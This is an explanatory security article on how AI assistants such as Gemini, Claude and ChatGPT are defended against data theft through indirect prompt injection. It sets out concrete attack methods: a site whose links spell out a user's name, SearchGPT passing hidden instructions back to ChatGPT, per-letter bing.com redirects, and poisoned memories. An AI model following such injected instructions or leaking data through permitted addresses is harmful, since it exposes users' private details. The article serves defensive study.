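Tenable describes Google's repair of the browsing tool in one sentence: "Google now prevents exfiltration from browsing in indirect prompt injections." This could mean that Google's software rejects certain addresses, strips personal details out of them or asks the user before fetching, or that Google trained Gemini to refuse more often. The sentence mentions only indirect injection, so the fix may not protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into Gemini. When Tenable confirmed the fix in June 2025, it established that its own attack had stopped working, which is weak evidence that differently worded attacks would also fail.

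Anthropic and OpenAI have published more detail about how their assistants handle the same problem.

### URL provenance

URL provenance is a record of where a web address came from. Software can use it to block addresses that the model composed itself. An address that existed before the model began writing cannot contain details the model added, so the software does not have to decide whether a page is malicious or a domain reputable.

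Anthropic built this kind of check into the fetch tool it released for Claude in September 2025. Willison (2026) writes that the tool's rules "deterministically block" an address into which the model has copied private data. Ordinary software makes this decision, so an attacker can't change it by misleading the model.

Anthropic's documentation, which Willison quoted when the tool came out, amounts to this procedure:

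1. Claude asks the tool to fetch an address.
2. The software looks for that address in the user's messages, in earlier search results and fetched pages, and in the results of tools that run on the developer's side.
3. If the address appears in one of those places, the software fetches the page.
4. If Claude wrote the address itself, or a program that Claude ran on Anthropic's servers produced it, the software refuses.

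If program output were not excluded, Claude could write a few lines of code that joined a domain name to the user's details, and the result would count as an address it had found. Willison tried the tool in the consumer Claude app and concluded that the address presumably had to match exactly.

Requiring an exact match with an address that had already appeared would have blocked the request in Tenable's test, because the full address, including the mock victim's details, was new when Gemini wrote it. Checking only the domain would have let the request through, because the attacker's domain was in the prompt. Tenable does not say whether Google now makes either check.

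The weak part of the scheme is the list of permitted sources. Willison points out that many applications insert outside material into the user's message, so an attacker's addresses can count as the user's own. An attacker cannot put details they do not know into an address written in advance, but they can supply many addresses and have the model convey information by choosing between them.

### The leak through Claude's fetch tool

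In *The Memory Heist*, software developer Ayush Paul (2026) used such a choice to extract personal details from Claude. He tested the ordinary chat assistant, which keeps a daily summary of the user's recent conversations and can search older ones. He first asked Claude to open an address containing his name on his own server, and the tool blocked the request. But Claude could follow links on pages it had fetched, and a site's owner decides which links its pages contain.

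Paul therefore built a site whose links stood for letters. Each page led to another set of links, and Claude spelled out Paul's name by following one link after another, which took ten requests after the home page. Every address came from a page, so every request passed the check. In the finished attack, Paul's server also recorded his employer and home town, while the conversation on screen looked normal.

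The attack still required Claude to follow the site's instructions. Paul found that simple injected instructions were unreliable and that Claude responded with suspicion to several cover stories. He then settled on a fake security check that asked AI assistants to identify their users. According to Willison, the site showed this check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder to spot.

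Anthropic did not pay Paul a bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetched. In July 2026, Willison described Claude as able to open only addresses that the user had entered or that its search tool had returned.

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI checks whether an address was already public. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company runs a crawler, a program that explores the web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's private data.

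Before ChatGPT automatically fetches an address, OpenAI's software looks for it in the crawler's index. If the exact address is there, ChatGPT can load it. If not, the software either has ChatGPT try another site or shows the user the address with a warning that opening it may share data from the conversation with another site. This warning is more useful than a bare request for permission to open a page, which a victim of the Gemini flaw might well have granted.

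OpenAI also considered a list of trusted domains and judged it insufficient. Many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted domain can end on an attacker's server. Willison has collected cases in which the trusted domain was itself the way out:

- The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could collect the contents of emails in a form.
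- Salesforce's list for its AI agents included a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered it and received customer data.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, so an attacker could have it upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

Checking the whole address would catch the first two of these leaks, because the data was in the address, but not the third, where it was in an uploaded file.

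OpenAI's rule would also have blocked the request in Tenable's test, unless the crawler had somehow already recorded an address containing the same details. Paul's site would have been much harder to use against ChatGPT because it created its pages on demand, and the crawler would have had to record each one beforehand.

### How much a choice of addresses can reveal

Both companies' checks let the model choose between permitted addresses, and that choice can reveal a limited amount of information. If the model picks one of N addresses and the attacker sees which, the request reveals at most log2(N) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, the maximum is about 5.2 bits.

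The personal details in Tenable's sample address contain 47 letters, not counting spaces and commas. Gemini could send them all in one request because it could write anything in the query string. Spelling them out with 36 fixed addresses would take 47 requests, one for each letter. An attacker with 4,096 fixed addresses, more than 100 times as many, could get at most 12 bits per request, only a little more than twice as much.

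In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger writes that OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak. An attacker would be limited to addresses in OpenAI's index, but he thinks any fairly large website probably already has 36 addresses in it. He suggests that OpenAI could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or stop ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session.

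If the assistant could visit each address only once, 36 addresses could carry at most about 140 bits in a whole session, equivalent to 27 random letters and digits. Reaching that maximum requires the requests to arrive in order, and Rehberger notes that they may not. If the order is lost, the attacker learns only which addresses the assistant visited, at most 36 bits. However, a ban on repeat visits would not have stopped Paul's site, because every address there was new.

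Some secrets are small enough to leak despite all these limits. One request could reveal whether somebody is pregnant or has a criminal record, because each of these facts is a single bit.

### Keeping memories away from the browsing model

A company can also keep private data away from the model that reads web pages. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 study that Matan co-wrote, found this arrangement in ChatGPT. To open a page, ChatGPT used a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT. This model had no access to the user's memories or the conversation. In the researchers' example, ChatGPT had a saved memory that answers should include emojis, but SearchGPT's answer had none.

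SearchGPT was easy to mislead. In one test, the researchers left instructions in a comment under a blog post, and SearchGPT followed them when asked to summarise the post. But it had no private details to send, so it could not have filled in a placeholder like the one in Tenable's Gemini prompt.

The protection failed when SearchGPT passed its answer back to ChatGPT. The researchers made SearchGPT end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT, and these became part of the conversation. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT read and followed the instructions, with full access to the user's memories. A bug in how the website displayed code blocks let the researchers hide the instructions from the user.

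The data then left through images in ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI checked links and images, but the check always approved addresses at bing.com, Microsoft's search engine. Bing gives every page in its results a fixed bing.com link that forwards visitors to the page. The researchers could not add data to these links, so they had Bing list a separate page for each letter and leaked the data one letter at a time.

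Tenable's researchers also got ChatGPT to save a memory telling it to leak data in every answer, so the theft could continue in later conversations. They did most of their work on GPT-4o but confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. Tenable reported all seven flaws and techniques to OpenAI and worked with the company to fix some of them.

Separating the models stopped web pages from directly instructing a model that held private data. A page could still influence ChatGPT through SearchGPT's answer, which ChatGPT reads much as it reads any other text. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to restrict what SearchGPT could pass back. Separation would also not protect against an attacker's text that the user pasted into the main chat.

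### Blocked pages, warnings and gaps in coverage

All these checks on addresses also block harmless requests. To look up a forecast, an assistant might need an address ending in "?city=Leeds", which Claude cannot write under Anthropic's rules. The software cannot easily make an exception, because "Leeds" could be an ordinary search term or the user's home town from a saved memory. Since Anthropic's change, Claude also cannot open the chapters of an online manual from its contents page, unless a search returns them or the user supplies their addresses.

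OpenAI's index probably lacks very new pages and pages made for one person, such as a shared document or a parcel-tracking page, so the user may get a warning for these. OpenAI rejected a short list of trusted sites partly because frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. Its own warnings can have the same effect if the index misses too many of the pages people want.

Users who will accept more blocking can turn on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Willison reports that it limits outgoing requests that could carry private data, and that OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones, in 2026. According to Anti-Abuse, users lose features including web images, file downloads and deep research, and OpenAI warns that data could still leak through third-party apps or new attack methods.

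A check protects only the tools that use it. Rehberger found that OpenAI's earlier link check was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps, and he warns that some of the company's developers may not know about the newer one. Yang and colleagues recorded a leak in their ChatGPT test six days after OpenAI published its account of the rule, so either the check did not cover that request or the address passed it.

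In November 2025, five months after Google fixed the leak in Gemini's browsing tool, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* described a very similar one in Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. Text hidden in a web page made Gemini collect login credentials and code from the user's project, then open an address containing them.

Antigravity restricted its browser to a list of domains, but Willison notes that the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor says Google dealt with the risks by including a disclaimer about them. Google also listed data theft through the browser as a known issue that it was working to fix, so it did not pay bounties for reports of it.

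Another leak used images, although Google had said in June 2025 that Gemini did not load them from outside addresses. SC Media reports that the security research group Noma Labs found the flaw, called GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker could plant instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. When an employee later ran a relevant search, Gemini would gather company data and put it in the address of an image on the attacker's server.

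### Training models and Google's defences in 2026

Restricting addresses does not stop prompt injection itself. An attacker who cannot get data out may still get an assistant to give a false summary or delete a calendar event. Training a model to resist injected instructions can help against all these attacks, but the model will still sometimes obey them. Willison considers that unacceptable in security, where "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will keep looking for the attempt that works.

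Rahman and Kim (2026) tested defenses against data theft in *The Framing Gap*. In their tests, either restricting where data could be sent or hiding the secret from the model that read the attacker's text stopped the leaks, but a published training method did not. They used GPT-4o and smaller models, so their failure rates may not apply to current assistants.

Google combines training with fixed rules. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that defending against indirect injection takes ongoing work. The post, published in April, lists three kinds of rule: user confirmation, checks on web addresses, and "tool chaining policies", which presumably limit which tools Gemini may use one after another. A central policy engine manages these rules, and engineers can block a new attack by changing its settings, which is faster than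 retraining a model.

The policy engine goes further than the defences Google described in June 2025, because it also has settings for tool calls. But Gavish does not say whether the engine now examines the address in a browsing request. He is also writing about Workspace, so his post is not evidence of how Google fixed the browsing tool.

Google gathers new attacks from its own testers, automated searches, outside researchers and public reports. It then generates variations on each attack, retrains its defences on some of them and keeps others for testing. To measure the effect of a new defence, Google attacks Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps with it on and then off. Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but he gives no success rates to compare with those Shi and colleagues published in 2025.
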